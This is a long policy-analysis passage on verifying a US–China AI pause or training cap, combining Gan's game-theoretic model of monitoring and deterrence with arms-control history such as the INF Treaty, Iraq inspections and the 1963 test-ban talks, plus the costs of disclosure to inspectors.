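Discovering a breach after the run has finished may still be early enough, depending on how long the cheat needs to turn its gain into a decisive lead. Gan's condition for a paused leader is that it can detect a breach and restart before the follower catches up. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. A leader that needs three months to restart would still be ahead if it detected the breach after seven months, but not if detection took ten.

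Nuclear inspectors can estimate breakout time from a country's uranium stocks and enrichment plants, and use that estimate to decide how often to visit. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse warn that there is no comparably mature science for predicting improvements in AI. The parties to a pause or a cap would therefore be unsure how quickly they had to detect violations.

Inspectors who find a forbidden run know which building it happened in but may not know who ordered it. A company may have defied its own government, or a state may have rented chips abroad through a front company. Under a strict pause, a government can support its claim of innocence by shutting the run down at once. Under a cap, it can also plead a counting error, and if the run was only 5% over the limit, that explanation may be true. Clearing an innocent party also matters, because Debs and Monteiro found that a rival may act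 on suspicion. A leader that restarted after a false alarm would end a pause that both sides were keeping.

Responding to a violation is easier under a cap than under a pause. Laboratories that train under a cap keep their teams and equipment at work, so they can expand quickly, and the other side can answer a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations with one of the same size. After a long pause, a laboratory may need months to restart, and its government has fewer options between doing nothing and ending the deal.

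### When the victim would rather do nothing

A government may have proof of cheating and still decide not to act. Gan's model shows when this would be rational. Restarting recovers a share of strategic control, but it costs more than waiting and makes catastrophe more likely. With the payoffs from the earlier example, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if only the cheat races and 40% if both do, the two choices are worth:

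- restarting: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The victim restarts, but it would do better to wait if the chance of catastrophe with both racing were above about 53% and nothing else changed. In the scenario on which Gan bases the model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader's threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research during the pause has made a race more survivable.

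This is awkward for supporters of a pause, because the danger that gives both powers a reason to sign also gives the victim of a breach a reason not to retaliate. A government that believed the gravest warnings about AI would be among the most eager to sign and among the least likely to retaliate if the other side broke the agreement.

Governments also hesitate because they don't know what a breach means. Germany annexed Austria openly in 1938, so Britain needed no inspectors to detect it. Shortly afterwards, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, was prepared to believe that the annexation was a first step in an expansion eastwards, but he cautioned against rushing to conclusions. Powell uses the remark to show how uncertain British officials were about Hitler's ambitions.

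One remedy is to agree on consequences in advance. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a possible treaty, considers penalties that range from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure. A written list would spare the victim an argument about what is proportionate, but it wouldn't make the victim more willing to impose a penalty that also hurts itself. A 5% chance of losing 10 units deters a cheat less than a 60% chance of losing 2. A threat to attack a nuclear power's data centres would be severe but hard to believe. Between the United States and China, a smaller response would probably deter more, such as the victim raising its own training limit by as much as the cheat exceeded its limit.

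Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would rather prevent breaches than punish them, because a catastrophe could make any later penalty pointless. They propose AI chips with a secure processor that blocks forbidden computations, such as a training run above the agreed size. Enforcement would then not depend on a government's willingness to respond to a breach. If changing the rules required both powers' approval, such chips could also make it harder to withdraw openly, since a country that left would still own chips that enforced the old limit. Governments may not want so strong a commitment, because each would be giving its rival a veto over how it used its own computers. Chips without the processor would also remain outside the system.

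The parties could also exchange concessions in stages. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that brings military strength, as the Golan Heights do. In the model, the states never fight if each concession shifts power only slightly, but they may fight if one shifts it suddenly, as giving up a mountain pass could. In an AI deal, the leader could release advanced chips to the follower in quarterly batches, each after inspectors had confirmed compliance. A follower that cheated would lose the remaining batches, and no single batch would change the balance much. Small steps can still add up to a large loss, because in Fearon's model the side making concessions would not gain by fighting at any step, so it keeps conceding.

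A scheduled restart reduces the need for detection. In Gan's scenario, a leader that paused for nine months and resumed on a fixed date would still be ahead of a follower that had cheated undetected from the first day. It would stay ahead if it then moved at least as fast as the follower's own research. The fixed date protects only the leader, because it would not stop the leader from secretly extending its advantage. Repeated short pauses would be harder to sustain than the first one. The follower's catch-up time shrinks as it accumulates chips, so each pause would have to be shorter than the last, and whichever side had gained ground could demand better terms at each renewal.

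## How much monitoring deters cheating, and for how long

A threat to restart deters cheating only if the other side is likely enough to discover it in time. Gan built a model, which several earlier examples use, to work out how likely detection must be and how long two governments would keep paying for the monitoring.

The model comes from a November 2026 working paper by a single economist, Gan, and seems to have drawn no published reply yet. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and takes responsibility for the result. The payoffs are invented. The follower's catch-up speed is based on targets from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that set those targets by its own judgment. The model's reasoning therefore deserves more trust than the dates it produces.

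### The gamble a cheat takes

The table gives a country's payoff in each of the game's four possible positions, before subtracting the cost of any monitoring.

| Outcome for one country | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances secretly and the rival does not answer in time | T | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both countries pause | C | 2.5 |
| Race: both countries advance | R | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it stays paused while the rival advances | S | 0.6 |

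Under the same assumptions as the other payoffs, the breakout payoff is 3.2. A country that cheats successfully has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, in which case it gets survival (worth 1) and full control (worth 4). Subtracting 0.8 for development gives 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether the other pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). Both therefore race, although both would do better if both paused.

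Monitoring changes this by producing findings, which arrive at random at an average rate of *m* a month. If the rival has a response window of *w* months, the chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−*mw*), and the cheat then gets the full breakout payoff. If a finding does arrive in time, the rival restarts and the cheat gets only the payoff from a race. Cheating on an honest partner doesn't pay if

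e^(−*mw*) × T + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × R ≤ C

Subtracting R from both sides and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

The temptation to break out, ξ (xi), compares what a successful cheat gains over racing (2.2) with what an honest party gains over racing (1.5). Here ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires 0.383/12 = 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

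At that rate, inspectors have only about a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. A cheat can expect 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5, the same as it would get by staying honest. This fairly small risk is enough to remove the incentive to cheat because, compared with staying honest, a cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. If being caught also brought a penalty worth 1, a 22% chance of detection would be enough.

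At this threshold, a government with these payoffs has no reason to attempt a breakout, but an attempt would still succeed about 68% of the time. The threshold therefore offers little protection against a government that wants control more than its rival supposed, or one that underestimates its chance of getting caught. A rival that wanted assurance might insist that no more than 10% of breakouts succeed. That would take ln(10)/12, or 0.192, findings a month, six times as many as deterrence needs.

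### What the two governments would pay

Each country pays η (eta) for each unit of monitoring, and Gan sets η at 27. A country joins only if cooperation is worth at least as much as racing after it has paid, so C − η*m* must be at least R. This gives the most monitoring it would accept:

*m* ≤ (C − R)/η = 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month

At the start of the pause, any monitoring level between 0.0319 and 0.0556 deters cheating at a cost both countries would accept. The lowest of these levels costs 0.86, more than half of the 1.5 that each country gains from pausing. At the highest, a breakout would still succeed 51% of the time. For the countries to accept enough monitoring to reduce that to 10%, the unit cost of monitoring would have to fall from 27 to about 8.

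Supporters of Plan A would probably think 27 is far too high. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China agreement in 2029, followed by a verified pause from 2035 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that its initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Governments that feared a catastrophe would consider this a very small expense.

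However, hardware in declared data centres may not be the expensive part, because inspectors also have to find secret data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, claims that a facility with the power of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) is detectable. It relies on one analysis for this claim and acknowledges that it does not investigate active concealment enough. Nobody can say whether 27 is too high until someone estimates how many timely findings a given budget would buy.

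### Why time runs out while both sides comply

The follower's 12-month catch-up time, from a six-month lag, depends heavily on diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. At first, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress and its own research supplies the rest. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. The six-month lag is plausible for China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. No comparable measurement supports the 12-month catch-up time.

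During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every year. Because the pause freezes both countries' AI capabilities, a follower that cheats in month 24 has the same gap to close as in month 0, but four times the research capacity. It catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12, which leaves the leader less than half as long to respond.

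A shorter window means that findings have to arrive faster, which costs more.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The two bounds meet when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9. By then nobody has cheated and the visible gap hasn't changed, but the commitment problem has worsened because the follower could close the gap faster.

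If the cost of monitoring is halved, cooperation lasts through month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause. After that, a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. If the cost doubles, both sides would need a window of 13.8 months to make the deal worthwhile, and they have only 12, so cooperation never starts. Cooperation also ends sooner when the leader is slow to respond. It ends in month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after cheating is found, and in month 10.9 if it needs two.

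Ready-made verification is therefore valuable however quickly negotiators can reach a deal. If a pause began while inspectors still needed a year to set up, the parties would be unprotected during the months when the response window is longest. They would then have only about seven months left before deterrence became too expensive. Cheaper tools would also extend the deal, but in the model they do so only if they lower the cost per finding, and a ready-made system wouldn't necessarily be cheap.

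Plan A's pause and the cap that Finke recommends would each last five years. A pause that ended in month 18.9 might still achieve much of its purpose. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month one cuts it to 7%. But those figures assume that the first country to finish developing the technology also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening against it. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

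### Rivals who are nearly equal

Without diffusion, the follower in the main example produces only as much research as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would, which seems low for China. Gan therefore also tries followers that are still six months behind but rely more on their own research.

| Follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Cooperation ends |
|---|---|---|
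| 81% (main example) | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| None, with half the leader's computing power | 6.0 months | Never starts |
| None, with as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 months | Never starts |

A follower's own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader, so a strong follower catches up much sooner. Deterring a follower that has as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring costs half as much, however, a window of 3.45 months is long enough, and a deal with this follower becomes possible at the start. Cheaper monitoring makes an agreement with a weak follower last longer, and may determine whether an agreement with a strong one is possible.

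If the two countries are equal in capability as well, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once and leaves the other no time to respond. In Gan's analysis, cooperation never starts if a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive. It lasts until month 12.4 if the decisive lead is 12 months, and until month 22.8 if it is 18. Fearon doubts that advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power, which suggests that a decisive lead would have to be large. That would help sustain an agreement between equals.

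Cooperation is also harder to sustain when the countries have unequal prospects, because a follower that expects less from sharing control has more reason to try to seize all of it. In the main example, each country gets half of the control if they race. If the leader would instead get 55%, cooperation ends in month 10.8, and at 60% it ends in month 2.9.

### Terms that would buy more time

The parties could also agree to match each other's safety research and let inspectors verify it along with the pause. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, a follower that did as much safety research as the leader would lower the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. The same proportional cut would lower the game's invented 10% risk under cooperation to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so a breakout is less tempting and both countries will accept more monitoring.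 A window of 5.44 months is then long enough to sustain cooperation, which lasts until month 25.5.

This result favors the proposal because the risk falls by 3.2 percentage points in the game but fell by only 0.7 in the simulation. Each point of reduction adds about two months of cooperation, so a cut of 0.7 points would extend it only to about month 20. The extension also disappears if verifying the research raises the total cost of monitoring by more than 27%. That cost is hard to predict. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, but ranks them by an informal assessment of their costs and benefits.

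The window is shrinking because computing power is growing. If neither country added chips, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling. It would also start out longer than 12 months, because that figure assumes that the follower keeps adding chips while it catches up. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes something similar, modelled on the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. The proposal would limit both chips and permitted models so that a rogue project needed two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, and would tighten the limits if leaked research shortened that time. The post argues for a long target to allow for error, since a target of three years might turn out to give only one, and a target of one year only four months.

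Such limits would make a deal less attractive, since uninstalled chips can't serve customers either. The post's author would even have some of the best existing models destroyed, including GPT-6. Better security at the leader's laboratories would be politically easier. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time at the start from 12 months to 14.9, and the leader could attempt this without the follower's consent.

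### How far the dates depend on the inputs

Small changes in the invented value of full control shift Gan's dates considerably. With everything else unchanged, cooperation would end around month 12 under the same formulas if full control were worth 6 instead of 4, and around month 30 if it were worth 3. Two governments could easily disagree by that much, and neither would know the other's true figure.

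The assumed danger matters just as much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another model of the choice between racing and a moratorium, puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and treats a complete pause as fully safe. With those risks in Gan's game, deterrence would be feasible only with a window of at least 12.4 months. The window starts at 12 months, so cooperation would never begin.

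The much higher risks in Gan's own simulation don't help either. A race is so dangerous that the threat to restart it is not credible at first, so cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the first day, but a pause is worth so little that the monitoring isn't worth buying and cooperation ends in month 0.1.

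A follower probably also gains little by overtaking a frozen leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats undetected for the full 36 months gets ahead, but it then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Such a breakout is worth 3.2 only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then.

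The leader might cheat too. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, but the leader's computing power also grows during the pause, which could shorten that window. If it does, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation ends in month 12.4. The original date of month 18.9 holds only if the leader would need at least 15.5 months of full-speed progress.

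The game assumes that findings are always true and that both sides know this. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that in practice, people have to decide whether odd figures come from a bookkeeping mistake or a secret programme. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that the parties would have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the rules of evidence. Even a small error rate would weaken cooperation a lot. If there were a 10% chance that a false finding would send two honest countries back to racing, cooperation would be worth 2.35 and, with everything else unchanged, would end around month 8. More monitoring might make this worse, because more inspections can produce more false alarms.

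The game also leaves out the harm from what inspectors learn, since the 27 covers only resources. If that harm grew with the amount of monitoring, it would act like a higher price, and no agreement could start at a price above 47.

### When each side expects the other to race

Even when monitoring is affordable and deters cheating, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because neither side would gain by stopping alone. A country that expects its rival to cheat does better to advance at once than to wait for inspectors to confirm the cheating. Gan shows when cooperation is possible but can't show that two governments would choose it.

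The same payoffs also determine how much trust cooperation requires. At the minimum of 0.0319 findings a month, complying and cheating have equal payoffs if the rival is certain to comply, so any doubt about the rival makes cheating the better choice. At 0.045 findings a month, a government should comply if it thinks the rival is at least 52% likely to do so. At the highest rate both governments would pay for, a 36% likelihood is enough.

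In the game, both countries prefer the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating, but only because they can count on each other to comply. Real governments would have reason to buy more. They would still need some trust, but the extra monitoring would turn the commitment problem into an assurance problem, in which a government with moderate trust in the other can safely comply.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem among firms. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm in the model wants to stop only if its rivals stop. If firms cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the others will give up first.

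If governments race, what they know about each other's capabilities affects how dangerous the race is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that can gain speed by giving up safety. Only the winner uses the technology, but a disaster would harm both. In the model, when capabilities become public, the states compete less if they are far apart in capability but cut safety to get ahead if they are close. On balance, public knowledge makes the race safer, unless a very small lead almost guarantees victory, in which case secrecy is safer.

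Their historical examples show both effects. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly in response. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, on the other hand, publicly revealed that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States sped up a satellite programme that had been a low priority.

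Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future research, and Gan treats the danger of a race as the same whatever inspectors reveal, so neither models a race that follows a failed pause. The two governments would enter that race knowing much more about each other than before. If they had learned that they were nearly equal, they might race recklessly enough to raise the chance of catastrophe from 40% to above 53%. The victim of a breach would then prefer to wait, so the risk of being found out would not deter a government that foresaw this.

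## When inspection reveals too much

Gan's game leaves out the harm an inspected state suffers when inspectors learn things unrelated to compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this harm, more than the fear of cheating, explains why states so rarely limit their weapons.

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, though rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreement. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, a fear that a state could remove by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse such inspections because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

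### How much access a deal needs

In the model, state B can arm and state A can watch it. In each period, A either makes B an offer or takes costly action against it, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to admit A's monitors and then whether to invest secretly in new weapons. The investment costs *k* and produces the weapons within the period with probability λ. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted monitors.

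Let *G* be the value to B of having the new weapons rather than facing A's punishment, and let *S* be what the two sides together save by having a deal. Leaving aside the discount for delay, B stays honest if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The right-hand side is B's expected gain from trying to arm. The left-hand side is the most A can threaten to withdraw, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because the weapons appear or because the monitors catch the attempt. With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 6 for *G*, 2 for *S* and 0.1 for *k*, the monitors have to catch at least 17% of failed attempts in each period.

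Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum, because A must not learn so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. A deal is possible if B can safely allow the access that catches 17% of attempts, but no level of inspection works if A would exploit any access that caught more than 10%. This is a further commitment problem, since A can't credibly promise to ignore what it learns. B may therefore keep inspectors out even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

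In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and watch each other. If inspection is too dangerous for either state, they reach no deal, no matter how little the other has to hide.

If disclosure did no harm, the model would always allow a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could disclose more until cheating gained it no more than arming without a deal. Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for inspectors as negligible beside the cost of arming, whereas in Gan's game that budget ends the pause. Coe and Vaynman's result also assumes that both sides save something by not arming, which is less certain for an AI race.

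### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the argument in three settings, whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons to hide, and a government refused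 entry to part of a rival's data centre could make the same mistake.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could count them, and the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary". Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch quickly to bombers, so limits on air forces needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them because its military stocks had run dangerously low. It had promised under the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how poorly equipped Britain was to keep that promise. A trailing AI power that is short of chips might be just as reluctant to reveal the shortage.

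In one case from the third setting, the obstacle shrank. During talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place, then concluded that it couldn't accept its own proposal. In the second round, from 1985, it asked for access to only one production facility and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders meanwhile decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

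Much of this evidence is what officials said about inspections, and they weren't always sincere. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have found unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. The Soviet Union changed its mind after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and a leader who wants a deal may see less risk in disclosure. The British cabinet papers and the Iraqi recordings are stronger evidence, because the speakers had no foreign audience to persuade.

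### Where AI data centres fall

The danger of inspection depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe) classifies military technologies by how easily an observer can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and a close look reveals more beyond what they came to check if the technology is widely used.

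| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various checks | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, and space technology since 1970: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. They rated 23 of these as strongly supporting the theory.

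A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites. The United States demanded inspections of both as part of a freeze on missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened silos and looked different from space rockets, so the United States dropped the demand and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this success, and Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets, but both probably helped.

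Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, failed. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose enough information to "create an unacceptable risk".

In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst category, technologies with many uses that are hard to tell apart. They had in mind limits on military AI, which inspectors could check only by examining the software. But a cap on training applies to every large run, no matter who the model is for, so inspectors only have to tell training from other computing, not determine whether the purpose is military.

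Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but training inside one can still look much like answering customers' queries. Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. He places frontier computing somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. This seems right for finding the buildings, but establishing what happens inside them is close to Vaynman and Volpe's worst case for an inspector.

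Governments could reduce this problem by moving military work to separate sites. A site with 1,000 of the chips from the earlier example would need more than six years to reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors might only have to confirm its size from outside. The number of such sites would have to be small, because many working together could exceed the cap. Moving the work would take time, which is a reason to start before talks begin.

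### The disclosure cost in the frozen-lead example

With a 20% chance of undetected cheating on both sides, the bargaining range in the frozen-lead example ran from 4.2 to 6.2 months. If inspection also exposes secrets worth one month of lead to each side, the leader demands at least 5.2 months and the follower accepts at most 5.2, so 5.2 months is the only lead they can agree on. If the secrets are worth more than a month to each side, no deal is possible.

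Less thorough inspection may then work better, as these invented figures show.

| Inspection | Chance of undetected cheating | Disclosure cost to each side | Leader accepts at least | Follower accepts at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | None | 6 months | 5 months |
| Light | 30% | 0.3 months | 5.1 months | 5.5 months |
| Thorough | 20% | 1 month | 5.2 months | 5.2 months |
| Very thorough | 10% | 1.6 months | 5.2 months | 5 months |

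Very thorough inspection catches the most cheating and still leaves no deal, while light inspection leaves a range of 0.4 months.

Whether a range of acceptable deals exists depends on the two sides' total loss from disclosure, not on how that loss is split, though the split can change the terms. Under thorough inspection, if the leader lost 1.5 months and the follower 0.5, the only acceptable deal would be a lead of 5.7 months instead of 5.2.

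The example treats disclosure as a pure loss, but some of what one side loses the other gains. If the follower learned a training method that saved it a month, it could accept a lead one month longer in return, and the range would move without narrowing. The range would narrow if the method leaked to a third country, because the leader would lose and the follower would gain nothing. It would also narrow if the follower could learn the method and then leave the deal, because expelling its inspectors wouldn't undo what they had learned. This is close to the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe.

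### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven.

Daley retells the dispute to show that neither number was a technical finding. If there were 50 suspicious tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would find the test 6% of the time and seven would find it 14%. But seven would also mean more than twice as many foreign visits. A secret American paper from 1963, quoted in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, judged that Moscow's main concern was military, because inspectors might bring home information about targets.

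The two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, as well as whether to allow three inspections or seven. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which "adequate" verification is a political judgment. Scientists can measure how often an instrument misses an explosion or gives a false alarm, but politicians decide how much risk to accept. Some also use the doubt to their advantage. A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The science was uncertain enough that opponents of a test ban could stress how well this might work while supporters stressed how hard it would be.

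An AI cap would invite the same argument. In Gan's game, a 32% chance of timely detection deters a breakout, but no instrument can determine whether that chance is adequate. An opponent could point to training runs split between many sites and call the whole agreement unverifiable. A government eager for a deal can make the opposite mistake and accept too little verification.

Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the deal in the rival country then demand more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying.

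Better analysis can help inspectors find a forbidden run in less data, but it can also help them infer from harmless-looking records how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. The rival may store the records and study them again with better AI in a few years. The inspected government therefore assumes the worst case when deciding how much access to allow, so better monitoring can leave less room for agreement.

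Daley argues that this feedback loop exists but doesn't measure it, and it doesn't always occur. The INF negotiators eventually asked for less access than they had at first. Better analysis of satellite images, which a rival will collect anyway, can reduce the need for inspectors. The loop is a greater danger when the analysis needs records that only the inspected side can supply. A cap on training would depend on such records much more than limits on missile silos did.

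### Ways to reveal less

Inspectors could ask only whether any training run had exceeded the cap and receive a yes or no, instead of reading a laboratory's logs. Cryptographers have a tool for this, the zero-knowledge proof, which is designed to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Daley adds a condition he calls filterability, under which inspectors receive the answer separately from other secrets and the inspected side can check what they collected and kept. He describes its use for frontier computing against a hostile state as conjecture.

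Limiting inspectors to narrow answers is in principle the most attractive remedy, because it reveals less without making cheating easier. However, a series of narrow answers can still reveal a lot. A daily yes or no on whether a laboratory is training would expose its schedule, while an annual answer would expose little but might come too late for a response.

Managed access lets inspectors in but limits where and when they go and how closely they look. It has the best record of these remedies. The INF Treaty used it, as did the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which restricted the time and place of inspections. The nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but none to military bases. Managed access works badly when the secret and the possible violation are in the same place, as they were in Iraq's Special Security Office. A neutral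 inspectorate that reported only whether a state had complied could help, but the case of Iraq, where the United Nations inspectors were also supposed to be neutral, suggests that neutrality is hard to guarantee.

The two powers could also measure what inspection gives away by having a team play the rival and try to extract secrets from the compliance data. Suppose the loss from disclosure in the frozen-lead example might be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 months. Two cautious governments would assume 1.5, and the leader's minimum of 5.7 months would exceed the follower's maximum of 4.7. If tests convinced both that the true figure was 0.5, the range would reopen, from 4.7 to 5.7 months. Tests before talks could therefore make a deal possible without any change to the inspections. The evidence so far is thin. Daley mentions a method that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined tasks,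 but those results are little guide to a whole system under attack by a state. Tests today also can't show what future AI might extract from stored data.

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, who propose in AI Frontiers that inspectors work inside the laboratories, doubt that the laboratories have many secrets left to protect. Employees move between companies, publish research and post breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign state can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware before delivery. If rivals can already steal most of what inspectors would see, inspection gives away little more.

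They are right that only the extra disclosure should count. But they don't measure how much states steal, and theft is unreliable. A spy may get one file and miss the next, while an inspector with standing access to code and messages would see nearly everything. Their argument also applies better to training methods than to military work on the same computers. It may apply less to China, since Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to harm closed societies more.

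If spies can see that far into a rival's laboratories, they can also see much of what inspectors would look for. Inspection would then expose little that the rival didn't already know, but it would also be less necessary, though a government would still find it hard to confront a cheat with evidence from a secret source. Laboratories may also become harder to steal from, and inspection would then put more secrets at risk.

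## What verification is ready in late 2026

No tool is fully ready in late 2026 to verify an AI pause or cap. Governments already use satellites and sales records for other purposes, and they could send inspectors quickly if the other side let them in. Engineers are testing monitoring devices on a few racks of servers. Chips that could enforce an agreement by themselves are still at the research stage.

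### Four tests of readiness

A tool is ready to verify an agreement between rivals if it meets four conditions:

1. It works against a state that is trying to defeat it.
2. It exists in the quantity the agreement needs.
3. Both sides have agreed how to use it and what follows when it reports a problem.
4. Both governments trust its results.

A prototype that works may still not be ready for use in an agreement. Suppose an American company builds a sealed box that plugs into a server and reports whether the server is training a model. Government hackers attack the box for a year and fail to fool it. The company has made ten boxes, but a data centre with 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers needs 12,500. There are no written rules on who may install the boxes or how soon an owner must explain an alarm. Chinese engineers also have only the company's word that the box doesn't copy the models it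 monitors.

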